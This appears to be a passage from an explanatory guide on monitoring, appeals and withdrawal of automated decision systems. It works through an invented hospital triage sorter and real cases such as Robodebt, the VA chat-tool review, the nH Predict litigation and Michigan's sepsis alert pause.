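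Tracking later emergencies can catch both kinds of change, as well as mistakes in the criteria themselves. Suppose about 40 patients a week visit the emergency department within seven days of sending a message that the sorter marked routine, mostly for unrelated reasons. If one in five patients with a missed urgent message is among them, a tripling of misses would raise the total from 40 to about 41, which nobody would notice. But a nurse could read those 40 messages in 80 minutes, and she would find missed urgent ones about eight times as often as in a random sample of 200. She should read them mixed with 40 other messages, without knowing which patients had an emergency, because hindsight makes almost any message look urgent. This method is slow, and it finds only patients who got worse and came to the same hospital.

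The invented hospital's plan combines these signals:

| Signal | Baseline | Alarm level | Reader | Deadline | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages flagged | 10% a day | Below 7% or above 13% | Data analyst | Same day | Chief nurse |
| Nightly replay of the test set | 6 misses in 540 | 10 misses | Technical team | Next morning | Chief nurse |
| Urgent messages found in the evening skim | 2 a week | 6 in a week | Head of quality | One working day | Chief nurse |
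| Urgent messages found only after a day or more | 1 a week | 4 in a week | Nurse in charge of the shift | At once | The same nurse, or the chief nurse |
| Urgent messages among the 200 re-read | 3 in eight weeks | 4 in four weeks | Head of quality | One working day | Chief nurse |
| Urgent messages sent before an emergency visit | 3 in five weeks | 3 in a week | Head of quality | One working day | Chief nurse |

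The last four alarms will each go off by chance about once a year. Several baselines are estimates, so the head of quality should replace them with real counts after two months. She should also have every reader sign for the figure, even when it is normal, because otherwise a month without alarms could mean either that the sorter is working well or that nobody has checked the figure. The medical director should hear about any missing signature within a day.

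### Who monitors and who acts

There is no general agreement about who should monitor an AI system after release. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Open questions included who should monitor a system, who is responsible for remedying incidents, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

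A hospital can answer these questions for its own staff by filling in a table. This is harder when the work crosses company boundaries, because each party sees only part of the system. The invented hospital knows what happened to its patients but can't examine the model, and the software company that can examine it doesn't know that a patient had a heart attack. Unless their contract specifies who tells whom, each may have only part of the evidence needed to prove a fault.

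Rao and colleagues also describe barriers to monitoring, which include cost, staffing and incentives. Participants said organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, especially when people have to check outputs. Qualified staff are hard to hire and train, and one participant warned that an organisation with too few experts could have blind spots and become overconfident. Competition rewards speed, customers have to be willing to pay for monitoring features, and companies have little reason to report their own incidents.

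Monitoring is also technically difficult. After release, the right answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, so nobody can tell how often the system is wrong. A bank that turns down a loan, for example, may never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The invented hospital has less of this problem, since a nurse can usually decide in two minutes whether a message is urgent.

The workshops and papers show which problems specialists worry about, but not how common they are.

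### What hospitals report

Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey in a study published in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate which inpatients were likely to get worse, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals with such models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, MedTech Dive reports.

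The next year's survey also asked about monitoring after launch. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models in their records systems monitored at least some of them, and 58% monitored all or most. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 53% monitored all or most in a wider group, which included hospitals whose models were separate from their records systems.

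The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a daily check to a yearly one. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, yet 18% answered "don't know". If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, warning signs are probably not reaching them either.

Chang and colleagues found in their survey that 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluation, and about a quarter named four. They compare this to the three lines that banks use, which is the favourable interpretation. It could equally be an example of the problem of many hands, and the survey doesn't show which interpretation is right. The IHI, a US healthcare improvement institute, describes an arrangement in which a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional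 share responsibility for each model, and the same doubt applies there.

Meanwhile, hospitals have adopted newer tools quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that 42% used AI to write messages in patient portals. Poor monitoring does not seem to have slowed early adoption. In the 2024 data, Everson and colleagues found that about 40% of hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 39% of those that monitored fewer or none.

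### Why failures go unnoticed

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, legal specialists and others. Nearly all knew that models get worse as patients, equipment and medical practice change, but most of their institutions monitored models ad hoc. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the hospital began with yearly checks. A computer scientist had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The institution found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

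Owens and colleagues use "responsibility vacuum" to mean that many professions take part in introducing AI but nobody claims the job of maintaining it. They suggest that this may partly be strategic, since institutions are not always liable for harms they say they never knew about. Their interviews with 21 people, all involved in research, can't establish a motive for hospitals in general. But a hospital that doesn't look for failures avoids paying to fix them, at least for a while. The invented hospital's acceptance record removes some of that advantage because it includes a prediction that about one urgent message a week will wait too long. If the log contains no such delays for three months, the safety committee can ask who, if anyone, has been checking for them.

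Radiology has more experience with AI than most of medicine, but monitoring is difficult there too. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the US. Most of the radiologists' AI projects weren't yet in full clinical use. The most common monitoring method was to compare the AI's results by hand with the radiologist's report afterwards. Some departments asked users to record the AI's errors, but it was hard to get them to do this consistently because it added to their work. Some radiologists thought they were responsible because of their duty of care to patients, while others thought they shared the responsibility with the supplier. Suppliers didn't always explain how to monitor their products.

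The invented hospital's logs depend on the same kind of goodwill. A nurse should be able to record a missed message with one click. Managers shouldn't praise a ward for a low count, because the easiest way to lower the count is to stop recording missed messages.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why a hospital needs its own baseline. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, provided hospitals with the model to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using it when outside researchers published a validation in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a later review, cites outside evaluations of this and other sepsis tools as evidence that a tool can perform worse in a new setting, and recommends independent validation before routine use.

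Even a good local result may not last. Owens and colleagues cite a report by the news site STAT suggesting that sepsis models can become no better than a coin toss within a few years. A hospital therefore needs both a local test and continued monitoring, even when the supplier has figures from other hospitals.

Better software would make monitoring easier. *Human Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System* (2025) describes a platform that Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed with its clinicians, managers and technical staff, because few tools let a hospital monitor all its AI in one place. People would still have to fill in the last column of the plan. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it came with a way to correct problems and local staff who could interpret the signals.

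### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) warned the department's health service (VHA) about the chat tools its clinicians were using. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

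VA OIG published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. Staff shared 135 prompts through an internal app, including 79 for clinical work, mostly writing notes and summarising care. The department had classed a separate tool that drafts notes from recorded visits as high-impact, which required the department to test and monitor it. It had not classed the chat tools that way, although clinicians used them for similar work. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record.

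The inspectors then searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and they found no mention of AI. If AI had played a part in one report in 1,000 and staff had recorded it, there would have been about 180 mentions a year. The absence of reports is poor evidence of safety, because the form had no category for AI and a safety manager might file a report under what happened to the patient without knowing that a chat tool had written the note. Nobody could check afterwards, because the records didn't show which notes AI had helped to write.

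One of the department's AI leaders defended the approach by citing the instruction to manage risk at the lowest reasonable level, which echoes memorandum M-25-21. But a clinician who corrects an invented symptom in one note can't know that colleagues elsewhere are correcting the same error, so somebody has to collect the cases before anyone can see a pattern.

The department has since given the patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and plans to add an AI category to the reporting form. It accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations in full and the other in principle, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. The invented hospital can easily avoid the tracing problem by storing the sorter's version, estimate and answer with every message. Without that record, a nurse investigating a heart attack in July couldn't tell whether the sorter had marked the patient's message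 as routine or a colleague had overlooked it.

### Paying for human review

Monitoring and human review take staff time that is also needed for other work. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after government cuts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted AI tools to do the work and report back. He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks and had a good framework for managing risk. He also expected the agency to monitor the networks and tools continuously. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

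This was one official's opinion, and it doesn't show that his department has stopped reviewing what its AI does. He is right that checking every output can use up all the time a system saves. People also check badly when almost everything they read is correct, as the head of quality's check on the evening skim showed. But the alternative also needs staff, because somebody has to read the tools' results and decide whether to believe them. At the invented hospital, software can track the share of messages flagged and replay the test set without a nurse, and would probably catch a bad update. It would not detect that the sorter was handling pregnant women's messages badly unless a nurse labelled some of them.

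*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a 2026 article about hospitals with few resources, warns that treating monitoring as general IT overhead can hide whether staff can take it on without cutting other services. The invented hospital's plan would take about 13 hours a week: seven for re-reading, nearly three for the messages sent before emergencies, and half a day for the analyst. The evening skim would add another 11 hours if nurses spend five seconds on each message. The hospital should subtract all 24 hours from the weekly time it expects the sorter to save.

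Cutting the nurses' evening skim would triple the number of long delays, and the hospital would lose one of its best ways of noticing if the sorter got worse. The skim will still look like an easy saving when money is short, because on most evenings the nurses find nothing. A safer way to save money would be to re-read the 200 messages monthly instead of weekly, which would save about five hours a week. The medical director should approve even that change in writing, because she accepted the remaining risk on the understanding that somebody would be checking.

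## Handling appeals and learning from them

The invented hospital's monitoring plan relies on staff to notice the sorter's mistakes, but a patient may notice one first. She knows that her calf has swollen since she wrote and that nobody has phoned, so she asks a nurse to look at her message again. Her request is an appeal, and unlike the reports patients sent during the pilot, it requires the hospital to make a decision about her case.

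An appeal can correct one decision and also show that the system makes a particular kind of mistake. A nurse who rereads the message and sends the patient for a scan has corrected the decision, but somebody still has to find out how many other patients wrote about a sore calf last month and got no reply.

In the hospital's responsibility table, the patient services manager is accountable for appeals, but the manager's job is to settle each one. The head of quality hears about appeals only afterwards, and nobody has to look for patterns in them. The hospital should give the head of quality that job, because she already reads the monitoring figures and would see whether appeals and other signals point to the same fault.

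This gap is easy to overlook because managers tend to judge an appeals team by how fast it closes cases, and a case is closed whether the team reverses the decision or refuses the appeal. The team usually can't change the system, and the people who can don't see the files. Finding a pattern also creates work, because if a wrong decision turns out to be one of 500 like it, the organisation ought to reopen all 500.

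### An appeals process that works

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about. The Digital Transformation Agency advises Australian government bodies to tell people when an AI system has materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and to explain in the same notice how to challenge the action. This applies even when the system only made a recommendation to an official. The invented hospital's message page already tells patients that software sorts their messages, but not which pile each message went into. An automatic reply could tell the patient that the hospital expects to answer within three days, and offer a button that sends the message to a nurse immediately.

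The reply should also give a reason that the patient can dispute. If the hospital writes that it treats a sore calf as routine unless the calf is swollen or warm, she can answer that hers is swollen. "Estimated urgency 0.6%" would not help her. The hospital should take the wording of the reason from the nurses' criteria, because the model's own explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

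The reviewer should be a nurse who can move the message to the urgent pile without asking anyone. She should read the message before she sees the sorter's answer, or she may just accept that answer. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that another or more senior officer within the agency review a contested action. It also tells agencies to make sure somebody can answer questions about the AI system's action in a court or tribunal.

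A three-day review would come too late for someone with a blood clot, so the hospital sets a one-hour deadline and treats the message as urgent until a nurse has read it. In other organisations, the people who appeal often bear the risks of waiting. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that US patients who appeal against an insurer's refusal to fund their next stage of care usually wait in hospital, often for five or six days, which can expose them to infections and falls.

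Relief during an appeal gives people a reason to appeal even when their case is weak. If patients press the button for 2% of the 8,100 routine messages sent each week, nurses will spend about five and a half hours a week on appeals. At 20%, they would spend 54 hours, and much of the benefit of sorting would be lost. The hospital should monitor the appeal rate, but it shouldn't keep the rate low by making the button hard to find.

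When the nurse reverses a decision, she records the cause:

| Cause of the reversal | Example at the invented hospital | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The criteria clearly made the message urgent | Head of digital services |
| Gap in the criteria | The criteria don't mention the side effects of a new drug | Chief nurse |
| New information | The patient adds by phone that her temperature is 39°C | Chief nurse, if the message page should have asked |
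| Handling error | A Spanish message went to the sorter by mistake | Patient services manager |

These codes help the head of quality tell whether ten reversals came from ten unrelated accidents or from one fault that affected ten people. They also let her set a trigger for re-testing. Suppose model errors cause an average of one reversal every four weeks. Three or more in a four-week period would happen by chance about once a year, so the technical team has to re-test the sorter on messages of the kind involved when the count reaches three.

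### Reversal rates and error rates

Organisations often publish the share of appeals that succeed, and it is tempting to treat this as the system's error rate. The two can be very different. The hospital's sorter doesn't refuse anyone, so take an invented benefits office whose AI system refuses 10,000 applications a year, 800 of them wrongly. Its refusals have an error rate of 8%. If 5% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 0.5% of the rightly refused, the office receives

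0.05 × 800 + 0.005 × 9,200 = 40 + 46 = 86 appeals.

If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 40 of the 86, or 47%. This reversal rate is almost six times the error rate because people with a good case were ten times as likely to appeal.

The office sees only the 86 appeals and the 40 reversals, and quite different systems could have produced them:

| Wrong refusals in 10,000 | Share of wrongly refused who appeal | Share of rightly refused who appeal | Appeals | Reversals |
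|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 20% | 0.47% | 86 | 40 |
| 800 (8%) | 5% | 0.50% | 86 | 40 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 2% | 0.58% | 86 | 40 |
| 4,000 (40%) | 1% | 0.77% | 86 | 40 |

In general, if R is the reversal rate, e the error rate, and a and b the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal,

R / (1 − R) = e / (1 − e) × a / b.

The office knows R but neither e nor a / b, so it can't work out the error rate from appeals alone, however many it receives. The reversal rate may fall because the system has improved or because the people with the best cases have stopped appealing.

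The office can settle the matter by checking some of the 9,914 refusals that nobody appealed, of which 760 are wrong. A caseworker who rereads 300 of them, picked at random, should find about 23 wrong ones, or 7.7%, with a 95% interval of 5.2% to 11.2%. Adding back the 40 reversals gives an error rate of about 8% for all refusals, with a plausible range of 5.5% to 11.5%, which rules out the other three rows of the table. At 20 minutes a file, the check takes 100 hours.

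### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people appealed and won, but the government carried on as before. From 2015 to 2019, it used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. Robodebt was an automated calculation with no machine learning. A computer spread a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year and checked whether the person would have been entitled to the benefits they had received.

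A hypothetical student might earn A$15,600 in 12 weeks of summer work, then nothing for the 40 weeks in which she studies and claims benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of A$600 a fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the public inquiry into the Robodebt scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy that the method in effect assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time jobs. The inquiry concluded in its 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

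Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. Lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, told the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, that the law would need to change. On 20 February the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that mentioned the law might need to change, and agreed that the departments should develop the proposal. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose that the government intended to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading.

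People who received debt notices could appeal to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal. *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a parliamentary transcript from the Department of Social Services, records a later minister saying that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made several of those decisions in 2017. The appeals worked well for the people who won, because their own debts were reconsidered.

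The second job failed because the government could lose a case without changing the scheme. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging. It also didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public. By not appealing, the government avoided a binding answer and the bad publicity that the Royal Commission thought would certainly have followed, and the public could not see how many such decisions there were.

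Inside the department, the decisions did not reach the people who should have acted on them. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key ruling or the 2014 legal advice. The New Daily (2023) reports her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than three decisions per person per month, so the branch could probably have read them if it had been anyone's job. Even without a close reading of every decision, a monthly count would have shown the problem if whoever filed the decisions had recorded "income averaging" as the cause of each loss.

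The scheme continued until November 2019, about three years after the tribunal's first decisions against it. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's later observation that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing so that a court could decide the question.

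The Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes. It also recommended clearer law on automation. More than two years later, in December 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency noted that the Attorney-General's Department was still developing that law.

### The litigation over nH Predict

nH Predict, an algorithm owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. This description comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The article also summarises the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in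 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, but no inquiry has yet established the facts about nH Predict.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, and that the company knew that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the central allegation false, and The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) reports that the company says it did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company accepts that people appealed on Lokken's behalf and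 that it did not cover his care after the refusal.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two concern the company's contracts, in which it stated that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, how staff incentives changed and what the company's internal AI Review Board did, but not the source code. The magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the tool, in 2019.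 The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the tool caused the increase.

By August 2026 the lawyers had not questioned any witnesses under oath about the facts. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued the same day, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not certified the case as a class action when UnitedHealth filed its answer on 4 September.

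Social media posts have called the 90% the algorithm's "error rate", and the benefits office could make the same mistake. If patients appeal 0.2% of refusals and win 90% of those appeals, 0.18% of all refusals are reversed. The appeals don't show how many of the other refusals were wrong.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), has better figures. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 companies that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public insurance mainly for older people. The companies refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all refusals (0.18 × 0.95). Nobody had tested the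 82% that weren't appealed, so on these figures alone, the share of refusals that a review would have reversed could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These figures cover admission, but nH Predict estimates how long care should last, so they don't show that the algorithm caused any refusal. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because it has received records it didn't have at first. Insurers have replied that the data are old, and an industry group told MedCity News (2026) that plans have since dropped about 6.5 million requirements for advance approval.

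HHS OIG plans to review a sample of case files on care after hospital stays, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. That review could show how many refusals were wrong if the sample includes refusals that nobody appealed. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that UnitedHealth's own latest review found minor issues in how the company develops its medical policies but did not evaluate how the company applies them. UnitedHealth's review therefore will not show how many refusals were wrong.

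### Legal rights to human review

In the EU, the main right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having a human make the final decision doesn't always avoid the rule. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but not a right to a new decision.

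The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations there can automate significant decisions more freely, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. The rules apply where no human has been meaningfully involved, so they still cover a decision that an official approves without reading it.

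It is unclear how either law would treat the invented hospital's sorter. A nurse eventually reads every message, which suggests that a human decides. But software alone determines which patients wait, and the wait significantly affects someone with a blood clot. The hospital would be wise to offer the review even if neither law requires it.

In memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", without placing unnecessary burdens on those people. Agencies may use an existing appeals process. But nobody can use the memo to force a review, and its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a US agency could run a system like Robodebt without triggering this duty. The GDPR doesn't have this gap because it covers automated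 processing of any kind.

### Who pays for finding the errors

One objection is that appeals make the people whom a system has harmed do its quality control. In the benefits office, 760 of the 800 wrongly refused applicants never appeal and get nothing. If an appeal takes five hours, the 86 applicants who appeal spend 430 hours of their own time to find 40 errors, or nearly 11 hours per error. The caseworker who rereads 300 files finds 23 errors in 100 paid hours, or a little over four hours per error.

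The burden is also greatest for the people least able to manage it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond to the government's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The government was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people from the scheme or give them more help, but it applied those protections inconsistently.

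Abolishing appeals would make things worse, because only the person affected can see some errors. A caseworker can't find a payslip in the file if the applicant never knew she had to send it. But the organisation can take on much of the burden of appealing by offering help by phone, continuing payments during the appeal and looking for errors itself.

It can also stop requiring everyone to appeal separately. Suppose the benefits office made 12 of its 40 reversals because the system had counted student loans as income. The office should then search its other refusals for student loans and reopen those cases without waiting for anyone to ask. Australia did this when it cancelled the averaged debts, including those of people who had never appealed, but only after collecting them for years.

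The objection therefore holds against an organisation that relies mainly on appeals to find errors, but it is much weaker against one that would find most kinds of error without them. If every patient at the invented hospital stopped pressing the button, the evening skim and the weekly re-reading would still find some of the sorter's misses.

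## Withdrawing or reversing a system that goes wrong

Suppose the invented hospital installs an update to the sorter in June. The update has passed its tests, and the hospital wants it because the March version misses urgent messages from patients of the new maternity clinic. In the first week, the nurses doing the evening skim find six urgent messages in the routine pile instead of the expected two. The chief nurse has to decide whether to withdraw the update and, if so, what to use instead.

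### Five ways to withdraw a system

| Option | At the invented hospital | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Patch it | The software company repairs the new version while it stays in use | A deadline for repairs in the contract |
| Restrict its use | Some kinds of message go straight to a nurse | A reliable way to pick those messages out, and nurses with time to read them |
| Return to an earlier version | The March version takes over | A copy that still runs, with its old settings |
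| Return to the human process | Nurses read in order of arrival | Enough nurses who are still practised at triage |
| Shut down the service | The hospital closes the message page and asks patients to phone | Staffed telephone lines, and a plan for messages already waiting |

These preparations are easy to neglect because nobody needs them while the system works. The March version is on the software company's servers, so the hospital has it only as long as the company keeps it there. When Australian agencies buy a model, the Digital Transformation Agency advises them to find out how the supplier handles versions and what controls they will have if the system malfunctions. Even a company that has kept the earlier version may need time to restore it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to reverse its GPT-4o update.

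After a year of working from the sorter's two piles, nurses may be slower at triage, so each should sort a batch of messages without it every month. Somebody should also try the switch on a quiet Sunday and check that no messages disappear when the hospital changes versions. The nurse in charge of the shift is allowed to use the switch at night, but that won't help if only the software company can load the March version and its support desk opens at nine.

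Some faults justify shutting a system down even when it is accurate. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to be ready to disengage a system quickly and safely after a data breach or a break-in, and to consider such cases in their continuity plans. If the sorter were leaking patients' messages, it would need to be shut down despite its low miss rate.

### The cost of delay

If the update has tripled the sorter's misses from three a week to nine, each week of delay adds six missed urgent messages, about two of which also get past the evening skim. Whether that justifies withdrawing the update depends on what replaces it. Leaving out the Spanish messages, which go to a nurse in any case, the hospital's choices look like this:

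| Response to the faulty update | Urgent messages that wait longer than a day, per week | Extra nursing time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | About 3 | None |
| Add a second evening skim by another nurse | About 1 | 11 hours |
| Keep the urgent flags, but have nurses read everything else carefully the same day | Fewer than 1 | 270 hours |
| Return to the March version | About 1.5 | None |
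| Return to reading in order of arrival | About 54 | None |

The figure for the second skim is optimistic, because two tired nurses may well overlook the same vague message. The last row matters most. In the old queue, one urgent message in five waited longer than a day, so the sorter is still far safer even when it misses three times as many as usual. Going back to the queue would help only if the sorter missed more than about 160 of the 270 urgent messages.

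The hospital's acceptance record requires the sorter to stop after four long delays in a week but doesn't name a replacement. A needless stop means only some extra reading if nurses are free to do it, but if none are free, stopping the sorter could cause about 50 more long delays a week than the fault itself. The record should name a replacement beside each stop condition.

### A stop rule for the invented hospital

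The six messages could be bad luck, so the chief nurse has to weigh the cost of a false alarm. If the update is faulty, returning to the March version prevents 1.5 long delays a week (3 − 1.5). If the update is sound, returning causes 0.5 (1.5 − 1), mostly among pregnant patients. The formula for the sorter's own cut-off works here too. She should go back if the probability p that the update is faulty satisfies

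p > 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 25%.

Suppose that one update in ten triples the misses despite passing its tests. The skim should then find an average of six urgent messages a week with a faulty update and two with a sound one. If the misses are independent of each other, finding k messages multiplies the odds of a fault by

(6^k × e^−6) / (2^k × e^−2) = 3^k × e^−4.

Six messages multiply the odds by about 13, raising them from 1:9 to roughly 3:2, or a 60% probability. Five messages would give 33% and four 14%. The chief nurse should therefore go back now, and after future updates she should do so at five messages, one fewer than the usual alarm level.

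She can also reduce the harm from a false alarm. If the maternity clinic's patients send 200 messages a week, a nurse can read them all in under seven hours. Suppose doing so reduces the additional long delays under the March version from 0.5 a week to 0.1. The threshold for p then falls to 5%, and four messages are enough.

A fault in the model is less likely when nobody has changed it recently. If a fault of this size appears in one such week in 50, six missed messages imply only a 21% probability of a fault. The cause is more likely to be a change in what patients write, and an earlier version of the model would handle that no better. The chief nurse should add the second skim and have somebody read the missed messages the next day.

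Some faults can't wait until the next day. If misses triple, they cause about 0.3 more long delays a day, so the hospital can wait until morning to decide with little harm. But suppose patients send 40 urgent messages a week about chest pain and the sorter starts marking all of them routine. Nearly two a day would get past the evening skim, and any of those patients might be having a heart attack. After the first such miss, the nurse in charge should send every message that mentions the chest to a nurse, then find out what happened.

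Going back to the March version protects only patients who write afterwards. The technical team should also run that week's messages through the March version and give nurses every message that the update marked routine but the March version marks urgent.

### The University of Michigan's sepsis alert

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee governing clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020. The model was raising spurious alerts because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

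Nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The committee's head, Karandeep Singh, helped write both the 2021 letter and a later study that counted the alerts. That study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), found that daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Across all the hospitals, the clear rise began in the third week, so if Michigan followed the same pattern, the committee acted within about two weeks of the rise.

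Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But the committee didn't have to settle this before acting, because nurses who can't keep up with the alerts can't respond properly even to the correct ones.

Neither publication reports what happened to patients after the pause. The hospital may not have lost much from the pause, judging by the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), which describes a proprietary sepsis model that was no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. The committee couldn't have known this in 2020.

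### Grok in May and July 2025

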